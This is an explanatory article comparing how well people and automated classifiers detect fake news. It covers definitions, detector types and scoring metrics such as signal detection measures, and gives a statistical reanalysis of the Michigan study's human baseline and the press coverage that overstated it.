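# How well people spot fake news, how detectors compare, and what the gap means for detection tools

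## What counts as fake news and how judgments of it are scored

Fake news is invented information presented as a news report. The practice is old, but the term became common around the 2016 US presidential election. According to figures cited in *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2018), the twenty most-discussed fake election stories drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook in the decisive months of that campaign, compared with about 7.4 million for the twenty most-discussed election stories from major news sites.

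Psychologists and political scientists study fake news by showing people true and false stories and recording which ones they believe. Computer scientists build detectors, which are systems that automatically label news items as fake or real. Some studies give the same items to people and to a detector, then compare the detector's score with the people's score, called the human baseline. The value of this comparison depends on what the study counted as fake and how it scored answers, and studies differ on both.

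### Fabrication, hoax and satire

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of fake news. The most widely used one, from Lazer, Baum and colleagues (2018) in *The science of fake news*, is "fabricated information that mimics the output of the news media in form" but lacks a newsroom's procedures and intent. They kept the term even though politicians had used it as a weapon, partly because it names something distinct. Golbeck, Mauriello and colleagues (2018), in *Fake News vs Satire*, also require an intent to deceive, which rules out satire, opinion pieces and honest errors in legitimate reporting.

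Intent makes fake news hard to define, because fact-checking sites establish whether a claim is true but seldom whether its author knew better. Zhou and Zafarani therefore offer both a broad definition (false news of any kind) and a narrow one (intentionally false news from a news outlet), and concede that most existing datasets support only the broad one. Researchers also treat intent differently when they define related terms. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of regulation, uses "misinformation" for falsehoods that people share without malice and "disinformation" for deliberate ones, whereas Lazer and colleagues use "misinformation" for anything incorrect or misleading, including fake news.

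From here on, fake news means a news item with a fabricated central claim, presented as genuine reporting. This definition excludes satire and honest mistakes.

Researchers often divide fake news, broadly defined, into three types: serious fabrications, hoaxes and satire. Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, take these types from earlier work by the information scientist Victoria Rubin. A serious fabrication reports events that never happened. One story in Golbeck and colleagues' collection claimed that Twitter had banned Donald Trump, and they rebutted it with a link to his active account. A hoax is false information that someone plants, often on social media, in the hope that ordinary news sites will pick it up. A site that falls for it has made an honest mistake, but the item still counts as fake news because the claim is fabricated. Satire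 imitates news for comic effect. Rubin, Conroy and colleagues (2016), in *Fake News or Truth?*, point out that it deliberately contains cues that it is false, because the joke fails if nobody recognises it.

That last difference affects test scores. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues warn that a detector trained on *The Onion*, the American satirical paper, may be learning to recognise absurdity. Satire and fake news can also be hard to separate. Golbeck and colleagues found many fake news sites with a "satire" disclaimer at the bottom of the page, though nothing else on the page was satirical. They dropped every borderline article from their dataset, which keeps the labels clean but probably makes the test easier than classifying articles on the web.

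Researchers can also label publishers instead of individual stories. Lazer and colleagues recommend this for measuring how common fake news is, because it avoids having to judge every article. However, it mislabels true stories from disreputable sites.

### False, or written by a machine?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have added the question of who or what wrote a text, which studies often confuse with whether the text is true. Everyday cases from disasters in *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) show that answering the first question doesn't settle the second. A person can post a false rumour, an AI system can restate an official warning accurately, and a real victim can ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of a plea for help.

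Yet much of the literature on "machine-generated fake news" studied only authorship. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, note that many of these studies treated all machine-written text as fake, whatever its content. In their own experiments, a detector trained on human-written fake articles and machine-paraphrased real articles caught 4.41% of machine-written fakes. It had apparently learned to treat machine prose as a sign of real news. A feature like this, which separates the two classes in one dataset but has nothing to do with truth, is called a shortcut. When machine-written articles made up a third of the fake training examples, the detector caught 98.04% of machine-written fakes.

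In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) separated the question of whether a machine wrote a text from the question of whether the text is true. They retrained Grover, a system with a well-known detector for machine-written news, to tell false statements from true ones. It could spot a single machine-written sentence inside a human article with high accuracy, but it was only 71% accurate at judging whether such sentences were true. On human-written articles altered by adding or deleting two negations, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that people write differently when they lie, while a language model keeps the same style whether its statements are true or false.

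People also score differently on the two questions. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 participants to rate articles on one scale from human to machine and on another from legitimate to fake, and found that they could not reliably tell machine text from human text. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which also asked the two questions separately, participants correctly judged the origin of true AI-written items 44.6% of the time and their truth 65.8% of the time. For fake AI-written items, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%. A finding that "people cannot detect AI news" therefore does not rule out that they are fairly good at detecting fake news.

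### Four kinds of detector

Style-based detectors work from the wording alone. They rest on the premise, described in *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017), that publishers who set out to mislead need a persuasive style that true articles lack. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues turned each article into numbers: frequencies of words and word pairs, eleven kinds of punctuation, the share of words expressing such things as positive emotion, readability scores, and grammatical patterns. A classifier then found the weighting of those numbers that best separated articles already labelled fake from those labelled real. Later systems replace these hand-picked features with a representation of the text learned by a neural network. Readers see the same words, but they have no set of labelled examples to compare them with and are unlikely to count punctuation marks. The method depends on a difference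 in style that skilled editing and language models increasingly blur, according to *SARC* (2025).

Other detectors check claims against evidence. Older ones reduce a sentence to a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (DonaldTrump, Profession, President), the example in *Fake News Early Detection* (2019). They then look for the triple in a knowledge graph, a large database of such facts, or try to infer it from the facts already there. Newer ones fetch documents from outside sources and compare the article with them. These detectors can look up information, while a study participant who isn't allowed to search must rely on what they already know.

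A third approach follows how a story spreads. It treats accounts or posts as points in a network, with reposts and replies as the lines between them, and looks for patterns typical of rumours. Almost none of this is visible to a reader of the article. The pattern would be most useful when a story is new, but, as Schuster and colleagues observe, it has not formed by then. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) reviews some recent attempts to get round this by generating a plausible spread for the story and feeding that to the detector.

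The newest kind of detector is a language model that someone asks whether an article is fake. It needs no training for the task. It draws on its training text, which for an old story may include the debunking, and with a search tool it can also check evidence. More input does not always help. *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026) cites a finding that performance stayed limited even when the prompt included a story's whole network of reposts and the comments.

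A detector's lead over people therefore has two possible sources, better judgment and better information, and a bare pair of scores cannot separate them.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Two imaginary readers each judge 100 true and 100 fake items. Reader A accepts 50 of the true items and 20 of the fake ones as real. Reader B accepts 80 true items and 50 fake ones. Throughout, "positive" means "labelled fake", so A gives a positive answer to 50 true items and 80 fake ones, and B to 20 true items and 50 fake ones.

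Accuracy is the share of all items labelled correctly. Recall is the share of fake items labelled fake, and the false positive rate is the share of real items wrongly labelled fake. Precision is the share of items labelled fake that are actually fake. It falls as fakes become rarer, even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

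| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 62% | 71% |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

A would look much better than B in a paper that reported only recall or F1, and B would look better in one that reported only precision. Their accuracy is the same, but only because the set has equal numbers of true and fake items. With nine true items for every fake one, A's accuracy would be 53% and B's would be 77%.

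The mix of real and fake items also determines the chance level, the score possible without any ability to tell them apart. On a balanced set, random guessing gives about 50% accuracy. If nine in ten items are real, answering "real" every time gives 90%, so an accuracy figure means little without knowing the mix.

Most detectors give each item a score and label it "fake" if the score is above a chosen cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises both recall and false positives. Papers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a single cutoff. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

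Agreement between annotators, the people who label items for a study, needs its own correction for chance. Two annotators who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from how often each annotator uses each label. Zero is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Golbeck and colleagues report 84.3% agreement in checking their articles, and with an expected agreement of 50% that gives (0.843 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.686, the kappa they report. The correction bites harder lower down: the 70% agreement between two annotators on one of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' datasets corresponds to a kappa of 0.38. Kappa is silent about truth, however. Two people who fall for all the same stories agree perfectly.

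### Separating ability from leaning

Readers A and B are equally accurate, but A doubts too much and B believes too much. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, measures accuracy separately from the tendency to doubt or believe. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue that research on fake news had been conflating the two.

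The theory supposes that every item leaves an impression of how fake it seems. Impressions of real items form one bell curve and impressions of fake items another, further along the same line, and the two overlap. The reader sets a threshold somewhere on the line and answers "fake" to whatever lies beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. In the simplest version, with curves of equal width, both follow from recall (R) and the false positive rate (F):

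$$d' = z(R) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(R) + z(F)]$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. For reader A, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c is −0.42. For reader B, d′ is 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 and c is +0.42. The two readers are equally good at telling fake from real. A negative c means that a reader is inclined to answer "fake".

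Their accuracy is equal because their thresholds happen to lie equally far from the midpoint. A third reader with the same d′, but so trusting that they call only 5% of true items fake, would catch 21% of the fakes and score 58%. People of identical ability can therefore differ in accuracy by seven percentage points.

The formulas need a correction when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite at those values. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use the standard correction, which replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. With 20 items, a rate of 100% becomes 97.5%.

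The sign of c also depends on what a study counts as a hit. Batailler and colleagues, like Hubeny and colleagues, count a hit when someone accepts a real item as real. This reverses the sign of c without changing d′, so in their papers a positive c means a lean toward "false". *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* reports a c of −0.23 and, correctly for its own convention, interprets it as a lean toward "false". Zhou and Zhan count AI-written posts as the positives, whether or not the posts are true.

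*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) uses two simpler measures for studies that have only average ratings. Discernment is the mean accuracy rating of true news minus that of false news. Skepticism bias is how far the mean rating of true news falls below the top of the scale, minus how far the mean rating of false news rises above the bottom. If acceptance counts as a rating of 1 and rejection as 0, A and B both have a discernment of 0.30, but A's skepticism bias is +0.30 and B's is −0.30. These measures track d′ and c only roughly. For example, the trusting third reader's discernment is 0.16, although d′ is unchanged.

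Real people can behave like Reader A. Hubeny and colleagues asked 274 Americans to judge 80 political headlines, half of them true. On average, participants accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones. Their recall was therefore 72%, but they also rejected more than half of the true news. A greater tendency to call items false can also make training look more effective than it is. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham in which participants spotted more misinformation after an intervention because they had become more willing to call any item false. Their ability to tell true from false had not improved.

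## Studies in which annotators and a classifier label the same articles

The most direct way to get a human baseline is to give a few people the articles from a detector's test set and compare the scores. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues at the universities of Michigan and Amsterdam did this in a 2017 preprint and published a revised version in August 2018. The revised version led to headlines about an algorithm that outperforms people. The results were more modest than the headlines suggested, and the algorithm scored higher than people on one of the study's two kinds of news and lower on the other.

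### Where the articles came from

The researchers built two datasets because they wanted fake articles that lacked the absurdity of satire and dealt with more subjects than politics, which is most of what fact-checking sites cover.

For the first, they collected 240 real articles from sites such as CNN, the *New York Times* and Bloomberg, 40 each on sports, business, entertainment, politics, technology and education. They checked the facts against other sources and cut each article to an excerpt of about 139 words. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write a fake version of each excerpt. The workers had to imitate a journalist's style, keep the names, stay close to the original length and avoid anything unrealistic. Each worker could submit only one fake. In one pair, Nintendo's Switch console will go on sale in March for $299 in the real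 story, while in the fake it has a promotional price of $99 for two months.

This method leaves no dispute about which items are fake. But journalists wrote all the real items and Mechanical Turk workers wrote all the fake ones, so a classifier that can tell the two groups of writers apart will score well even if it has learned nothing about deception. The researchers had worried about this, but thought the workers had imitated news style successfully.

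The second dataset has 100 fake and 100 real celebrity stories from online magazines and tabloids, sorted using gossip-checking sites such as GossipCop. The researchers collected the stories in pairs about the same person. Some early pairs were almost useless because the real story merely denied the fake one ("Aniston did NOT get into fight with husband"). In that case, they replaced the denial with a story about the couple enjoying dinner, published on the day of the alleged fight. These fakes had circulated as news, which makes them more realistic than the rewrites. They averaged 399 words, while the real stories averaged 709.

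### What the classifier could do

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which treats each article's feature values as the coordinates of a point and finds the flat boundary that separates fake from real points by the widest margin. It used 2,131 features for the 480 articles in the six-domain set and 2,751 for the 200 celebrity articles. With so many more features than articles, some boundary will almost always separate the training articles perfectly, so a score on those articles would not show how well the classifier labels new ones.

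The researchers therefore used five-fold cross-validation. They split the articles into five parts, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. The accuracies below are averages over the five rounds.

| Features | Six-domain set | Celebrity set |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 78% | 50% |
| Punctuation | 71% | 70% |
| Word categories, with punctuation | 70% | 67% |
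| Grammar | 65% | 67% |
| Words and word pairs | 62% | 67% |
| All features | 74% | 73% |

The accuracy of "up to 78%" cited in the preprint's introduction came from the readability features, which include standard readability formulas and counts of syllables, long words and paragraphs. This feature group was the most accurate on the six-domain set but did no better than chance on celebrity news. One plausible reason is that journalists wrote the real articles in the six-domain set and Mechanical Turk workers wrote the fake ones, so readability may have separated the two groups of writers. The real and fake celebrity stories both came from entertainment publications. Picking the best of eight feature groups after seeing their scores also slightly overstates its accuracy. For the comparison with people, the researchers used the classifier with all features, which was the fairer choice.

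### The two annotators

Two unpaid volunteers labelled every article in each dataset as "Fake" or "Legitimate". They saw the articles in random order and had already come across fewer than 5% of them.

| | Six-domain set (480 articles) | Celebrity set (200 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A1, accuracy | 71% | 80% |
| Annotator A2, accuracy | 70% | 77% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 74% | 73% |
| Agreement between A1 and A2 | 70% | 73% |
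| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues concluded that people are better at detecting fake celebrity news, while their system "outperforms humans" on more serious and diverse news.

The agreement figures don't measure accuracy, since two annotators can agree on a wrong answer. The two are easy to confuse, especially as A2's accuracy on the six-domain set is also 70%. The preprint's conclusion that people are better at identifying fake celebrity news comes directly after the agreement figures and before any accuracy scores, but agreement cannot show this.

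The two annotators were wrong about the same articles more often than chance would predict, so some articles are deceptive enough to fool more than one reader. There are only two labels, so whenever the annotators disagree, exactly one of them is right. The sum of their accuracies therefore equals twice the share of articles that both got right, plus the share on which they disagreed. For the six-domain set, 0.71 + 0.70 = 2x + 0.30, where x is the share both got right, or about 55%. Both were wrong on about 15%, or some 70 articles. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 42. On celebrity news, both were wrong about 8% of the time, against an expected 5%.

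### Was the difference larger than chance?

A lead of three percentage points on 480 articles is 14 articles. Whether that means anything depends on how much the gap would move if the researchers repeated the test with fresh articles of the same kind. The standard error measures this movement. For two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ articles each, treated as independent, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

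For A1 and the classifier on the six-domain set, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the classifier's 3-point lead is about one standard error. Researchers usually require about two before they rule out chance. On celebrity news, the standard error is 4.2 points, and the classifier's 7-point deficit is about 1.7 standard errors. The comparisons with A2 are also inconclusive. The classifier's 4-point lead on the six-domain set is 1.4 standard errors, and its 4-point deficit on celebrity news is 0.9. It would take a test of about 1,700 articles to distinguish a true 3-point lead from chance.

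However, the scores aren't independent, because the annotators and the classifier labelled the same articles. An obviously fake article is probably easy for both. The right method for such data is a paired test, and the usual one is McNemar's. It ignores every article that both sides got right or both got wrong, since those can't favour either side. If $b$ is the number of articles that only the classifier got right and $c$ the number that only the annotator got right, then

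$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant at the conventional 5% level. The preprint gives the accuracies but not $b$ and $c$, so nobody can run the test from its tables. It is still possible to work out what the test would require. On the six-domain set $b - c$ is about 14, and z reaches 1.96 only if the classifier and A1 disagreed on no more than about 50 of the 480 articles. The two annotators disagreed with each other on 144. It is hard to believe that a punctuation-counting classifier agreed with A1 far more often than another person did, so the lead on serious news is almost certainly within the range of chance.

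The celebrity result is closer to significance. Again, the difference would be significant only if the classifier and A1 disagreed on no more than about 50 articles, but here that is out of 200. The two annotators disagreed on 54. If the classifier and A1 also disagreed on 54, z would be 1.9, just below the significance threshold.

The change between the datasets has slightly better support than the result on either one. A1 went from 3 points behind the classifier to 7 points ahead, a swing of 10 points, or about two standard errors. A2's swing was 8 points, or about one and a half standard errors. But the datasets differ in subject, length and how the fakes came about, so the swings alone can't show that gossip caused them.

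All of these calculations treat the articles as a sample and the annotators as fixed, so at best they could show that this classifier beats A1. Two volunteers are too few to show how much readers vary, and another pair might have scored 60% or 80%.

The design may also have helped the annotators. Both labelled all 480 articles in the six-domain set, so each saw the Switch priced at $299 in one article and $99 in another. A reader who remembers the first story when the second appears knows that one of them is false, a hint that someone scrolling through a news feed doesn't get.

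### The 76% and the 70%

In the published version, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues changed the main reported accuracy from 78% to 76%. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Saikh, De and colleagues, 2020), which reused the data, lists the published results as 74% on the six-domain set and 76% on the celebrity set, which had by then grown to 250 fake and 250 real articles. *SGG* (Gautam and Jerripothula, 2020), which also reused the data, describes a celebrity set of 500 articles. So the 76% is the classifier's accuracy on celebrity news, where annotators had beaten it in the preprint.

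The press coverage reversed this. A 2018 University of Michigan press release, *Fake news detector algorithm works better than a human*, compared the system's 76% with "a human success rate of 70 percent". The release ties the 76% to stories taken directly from the web, which agrees with the later papers, but it doesn't tie the 70% to any dataset. In the preprint, 70% appears only in the results for the six-domain set, as A2's accuracy and as the agreement rate. The annotators scored 77% and 80% on celebrity news, slightly above the system's 76%. Unless people did far worse on the enlarged celebrity set than on the original one, the release compared the system's score on celebrity news with a person's score on serious news.

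The release also presents 76% as the share of fakes the system found, which would be its recall, but the figure is its accuracy on real and fake items together. It gives the impression that the team trained the system on the crowdsourced rewrites and then tested it on the web stories. In the preprint, accuracy with that setup was 51%.

Two days before the researchers presented the paper, the technology site The Next Web published *This fake news detection algorithm outperforms humans* (2018). The researchers' preprint more cautiously concludes that the best models are "comparable to human ability", and Rada Mihalcea, the computer scientist behind the project, said in the release that 76% "leaves a fairly large margin of error".

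Later detectors clearly outperformed the preprint's two volunteers on the six-domain set. On celebrity news, two more years of work brought detectors only about level with the volunteers. A neural network by Saikh and colleagues reached 83.3% on the six-domain set and 79% on celebrity news, while Gautam and Jerripothula's detector reached 95% and 78%, respectively.

A plagiarism score may explain a good part of the gap between 95% and 78%. Gautam and Jerripothula ran every article through Grammarly, a commercial proofreading program, and used its output as features. These include the plagiarism score, which Grammarly computes by comparing the text with billions of web pages. In the example they print, the real article scores 90 for plagiarism and the fake one scores 0. This difference is expected because the real articles come from news sites and the fakes have never appeared anywhere, and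 it has nothing to do with truth. The score would be much less useful on celebrity news, where both real and fake stories came from the web.

### People and classifiers with the same information

A person and a classifier can label the same article but work from different information. Spezzano, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *That's Fake News!*, tried to control for this at Boise State University. They took 384 political and other news articles, half of them fake, that fact-checkers at PolitiFact and BuzzFeed had individually labelled. They showed 175 psychology students either an excerpt from an article's text or its title together with the image, the political leaning of the source, or both. They gave a simple classifier features of the same parts.

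| What they saw | Students | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Text excerpt | 53% | 71% |
| Title and source's leaning | 56% | 81% |
| Title and image | 62% | 78% |
| Title, image and source's leaning | 62% | 83% |

These gaps, of 16 to 25 points, are much larger than the ones in the Michigan study, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The students did worst when they had only the text, and their written reasons suggest why. Many took a neutral tone, statistics and quotations as signs of professional reporting, but in the researchers' analysis of the articles, only quotations were more common in the true ones. Students were more often right than wrong when they commented on the picture ("Pictures look fake and photoshopped"), but more often wrong when they commented on the person in the story. One student who guessed wrong explained that the story "sounds like something the Clintons would do".

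Telling the students the source's political leaning, on a scale from extreme left to extreme right, did not help them once they had the title and image, but it raised the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 83%. Spezzano and colleagues suggest that readers may distrust such labels or favour sources on their own side. A simpler explanation is that the classifier trained on hundreds of labelled articles and could learn how often each leaning went with fake news, while the students got no feedback on their answers and had no way to learn this.

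The researchers also say the whole comparison cannot be made fair, because the classifier learned from 384 labelled articles and the students from an unknown number of years of reading news. The students judged articles from a sample of 32, while the classifier's score covers all 384. If those 32 happened to be harder than average, that would have widened the gap.

The researchers also tested whether people and the classifier make the same mistakes. They counted an article as a human mistake if no more than 60% of the students who saw it got it right. With text excerpts, the classifier also mislabelled 38.1% of those articles (8 of 21, calculated from the sample of 32) and got the other 13 right. The researchers infer that a detector could correct most of people's mistakes. That holds only if readers follow the detector when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong, which the study didn't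 test because the students never saw the classifier's verdicts.

### A baseline of 94.5%

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-FusionNet*, report a very different human score, an F1 of 0.945 compared with 0.938 for their detector, with similar accuracies. The detector combines a language model for the text with a second model for the image, and adjusts how much each counts for every article. Ten annotators labelled 500 items from the test set, half of them fake. At least three annotators judged each item, and a majority vote or a senior expert settled disagreements.

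He and colleagues read this as a slight human advantage, but the difference is only about half a standard error, so the sample doesn't show that either is better. The reported human accuracy of 0.945 also doesn't match any whole number of correct verdicts out of 500, since 472 gives 0.944 and 473 gives 0.946. Perhaps they averaged over annotators in a way they don't describe. The detector's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on the 500 items also match its scores on the full test set to three decimal places, which would be unlikely for a random sample.

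Even at face value, 94.5% is the accuracy of a small panel with an expert to break ties, not of a single reader. The panel was scored against labels from other people, since the researchers had built their collection of about 80,000 items by manual annotation, and they describe no fact-checking. If the first annotators judged items by how they looked, a second group that did the same would score very well, whether or not the items were true.

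### Why people score 53% in one study and 94% in another

Human accuracy varies across these studies. Near the low end, participants in *Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News* (2022) correctly identified 54% of real articles and 52% of fake ones, which is close to chance.

Part of the variation comes from differences among the fakes. The Mechanical Turk workers were told to avoid anything unrealistic, so in a story about a cheap Nintendo console, a reader could find little wrong except the price. The celebrity fakes were more far-fetched, and people caught more of them. Fakes collected by fact-checkers are probably hard to spot because fact-checkers tend to pick stories that many people already believe. Fake online reviews give readers almost nothing to go on, since they can't know whether a stranger really stayed at a hotel. In an older study of such reviews that Spezzano and colleagues cite,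 people scored between 53% and 62% and a classifier scored about 90%.

What people see also affects their accuracy, but more text does not always help. Ruffo (2021) tested 7,298 volunteers in *FakeNewsLab* and found that showing them the full article instead of the title did not make them more accurate. The Boise State students did better with a headline and a picture than with an excerpt.

The gap depends just as much on what information the classifier gets. Spezzano and colleagues cite research on Wikipedia hoax articles in which people were 66% accurate and a classifier was 86% accurate. When the researchers restricted the classifier to the information that people had, its accuracy fell to 47%. A classifier can also use quirks of a dataset that readers don't know about. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports that in one widely used dataset, the tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99%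 of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones.

The comparison also depends on whether the baseline is one person or several. Suppose three annotators as good as A1, each 71% accurate, had voted on every article in the six-domain set. If their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would have been right about 80% of the time, and the classifier would have trailed by 6 points instead of leading by 3. The actual gain from voting would have been smaller, because A1 and A2 tended to miss the same articles.

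## Celebrity gossip compared with serious news

The two volunteers who labelled articles for Pérez-Rosas and colleagues scored 9 and 7 percentage points higher on celebrity stories than on the six-domain set. Those gaps are about 2.6 and 1.9 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. People may be better at judging gossip, or the gaps may come from the many other differences between the two sets of articles.

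### What else differed

Publishers wrote the celebrity fakes to attract readers, while paid workers wrote the other fakes to order and were told to keep them realistic. The fake celebrity story printed in the preprint claims that a reality-TV star is having an affair with a football player. It relies on an unnamed insider but also quotes the star's representatives, who say there is "no truth whatsoever" to the reports. Because the story includes this denial, a reader could doubt it without knowing anything about the star. It is unknown how many of the other 99 celebrity fakes had similar clues.

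The celebrity stories were also three to five times as long as the excerpts in the six-domain set, so the volunteers had more text to judge from. Within the celebrity set, real stories averaged 709 words and fakes 399, so length alone could help tell them apart. If lengths in each group had a standard deviation of 300 words, someone who called every story under about 550 words fake would be right about 70% of the time without reading any of them.

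The shortcut was probably weaker than that. The classifier scored 50% on celebrity news using readability features, which include counts of characters, syllables and paragraphs, all of which rise with length. Perhaps a few very long real stories raised the average. The volunteers would also have had to guess the rule, since nobody told them which answers were right.

The six-domain set could have partly tested whether entertainment news is easier for people to judge. It includes 80 entertainment articles, 40 real and 40 fake, and workers wrote those fakes to order, as they did in the other domains. If entertainment news is easier, the volunteers should have done better on these 80 articles than on the other 400. The preprint doesn't break down their scores by domain, and even if it did, a 9-point difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors with so few articles.

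### Separating the subject from the origin of the fakes

Together, these scores and those of the Boise State students in Spezzano and colleagues' study, who judged mainly political articles, cover three of the four possible combinations.

| | Fakes from the web | Fakes written to order |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news | 77–80% (two volunteers) | no score |
| Serious news | 53–62% (175 students) | 70–71% (two volunteers, six domains) |

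The students judged web fakes and did worse than anyone else in the table, which suggests that web fakes are not generally easier to spot than fakes written to order. This supports the subject explanation, but only weakly, because the students were different people who saw an excerpt or a headline instead of the whole article, and fact-checkers had picked the stories.

A proper experiment would use the same readers in all four cells. Each cell might have 50 stories, half of them fake, cut to the same length and published in the same few months. Unlike the 2017 volunteers, no reader would see both the real and the fake version of a story. Readers would also say whether they had heard of the people involved, and the researchers would report recall and false positive rates separately, in case people are quicker to call gossip fake whether or not it is.

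The number of stories matters more here than the number of readers. Some stories fool nearly everyone and others nearly no one. Suppose the share of readers who get a story right varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 stories per domain, the standard error of the difference between domains is then

$$20 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{100}} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

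even with an unlimited number of readers. An 8-point advantage for gossip would stand out clearly. If it appeared in both columns, the subject would be the likely cause. If it appeared only for web fakes, the better explanation would be that gossip sites publish less plausible inventions than political ones do.

### How readers do on other topics

No experiment seems to have compared celebrity gossip with serious news, and few studies compare topics at all. Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, describe the role of topic as "scarcely investigated". *A New Approach to Measuring Belief in Misinfo* criticises the field for concentrating on politics when false stories also cover science and human interest.

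The largest body of evidence is Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 303 results from 67 papers. They sorted the results into political news (196), covid-19 news (54) and other topics (53), which include health, science, economics and history. Average discernment across all studies was 1.12 standard deviations. It was 0.26 lower for political news than for covid-19 news, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 lower to no difference. Discernment for other topics was almost the same as for covid-19 news, and skepticism bias hardly varied by topic.

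People may be slightly worse at judging political news, but the result is borderline. The topic varied between studies, not within them, so the political studies may just have used harder headlines. Pfänder and Altay had no category for celebrity news. They also excluded nearly all studies in which researchers had invented the false news, so their results can't show how invented stories compare with fake news from the web.

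Bertolotti and colleagues randomly assigned 3,025 Italians to judge six headlines about the war in Ukraine, climate change or vaccination. Participants got 73% right on Ukraine, 70% on climate change and 67% on vaccination. The researchers suggest that scientific topics are harder because fewer people have the background knowledge, but they also note that Ukraine was prominent in the news when they collected the data in the summer of 2024.

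These gaps are weak evidence of how hard each topic is outside the study. The researchers had pre-tested their headlines and rewritten the ones that were too easy or too hard, partly to make the topics equally difficult. Each topic also had only six headlines, so one or two unusually tricky vaccination headlines could account for the whole difference.

Shephard, Robertson and colleagues (2023) found far larger differences in *Everyday non-partisan fake news*, which tested 82 politics students in Scotland on seven topics. They made many of the fakes by exaggerating a number in a real story or reversing the story's direction, much as the Mechanical Turk workers had done. The last column below is discernment, the first figure minus the second.

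| Topic | Real items judged real | Fake items judged real | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 73% | 35% | +38 |
| Europe | 64% | 35% | +29 |
| Crime | 64% | 55% | +9 |
| Immigration | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Scotland | 54% | 55% | −1 |
| Education | 52% | 57% | −5 |
| Health | 66% | 74% | −8 |

On health, students believed the fake items more often than the real ones. On immigration, they couldn't tell real from fake and doubted both. The researchers suggest that the mostly left-leaning group may have been reluctant to believe any news on the subject. Each topic had only three real and three fake items, so the ranking could easily change with new ones. Still, "serious news" evidently covers items of very different difficulty, and the 46-point gap between economy and health makes a single human baseline for the category look rather arbitrary.

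None of these studies included celebrity news, and neither did *Credibility Perceptions and Detection Accuracy of Fake News Headlines on Social Media* (Luo, Hancock and Markowitz, 2020). Its participants judged headlines on politics, science and health with an average accuracy of about 51%. Half of the headlines were real, but participants marked only 44.6% as real in one experiment and 40% in the other, according to the review *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news*.

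*Tweeting is Believing?*, a 2012 study of Twitter by Morris, Counts and colleagues, included tweets about entertainment. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, participants found tweets about science more credible than tweets about politics or entertainment, and their credibility ratings had no connection with whether a tweet was true. People may therefore be more suspicious of entertainment news than of science news without being better at judging whether it is true.

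### Detectors that move to a new domain

There is much more evidence about detectors, beginning with the Michigan study. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained their classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%, depending on which dataset they trained it on and which features they used.

| Features | Trained on celebrity, tested on six domains | Trained on six domains, tested on celebrity |
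|---|---|---|
| Word categories, with punctuation | 60% | 61% |
| Readability | 61% | 51% |
| All features | 56% | 51% |

Using all features, the classifier trained on the six-domain set labelled almost every celebrity story legitimate. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught about 4 of the 100 fakes. The researchers attribute this to deception taking a different linguistic form in each domain. A simpler possibility is that the classifier learned to tell journalists from Mechanical Turk workers. Professional writers probably wrote nearly all the celebrity stories, so such a classifier would label nearly all of them legitimate.

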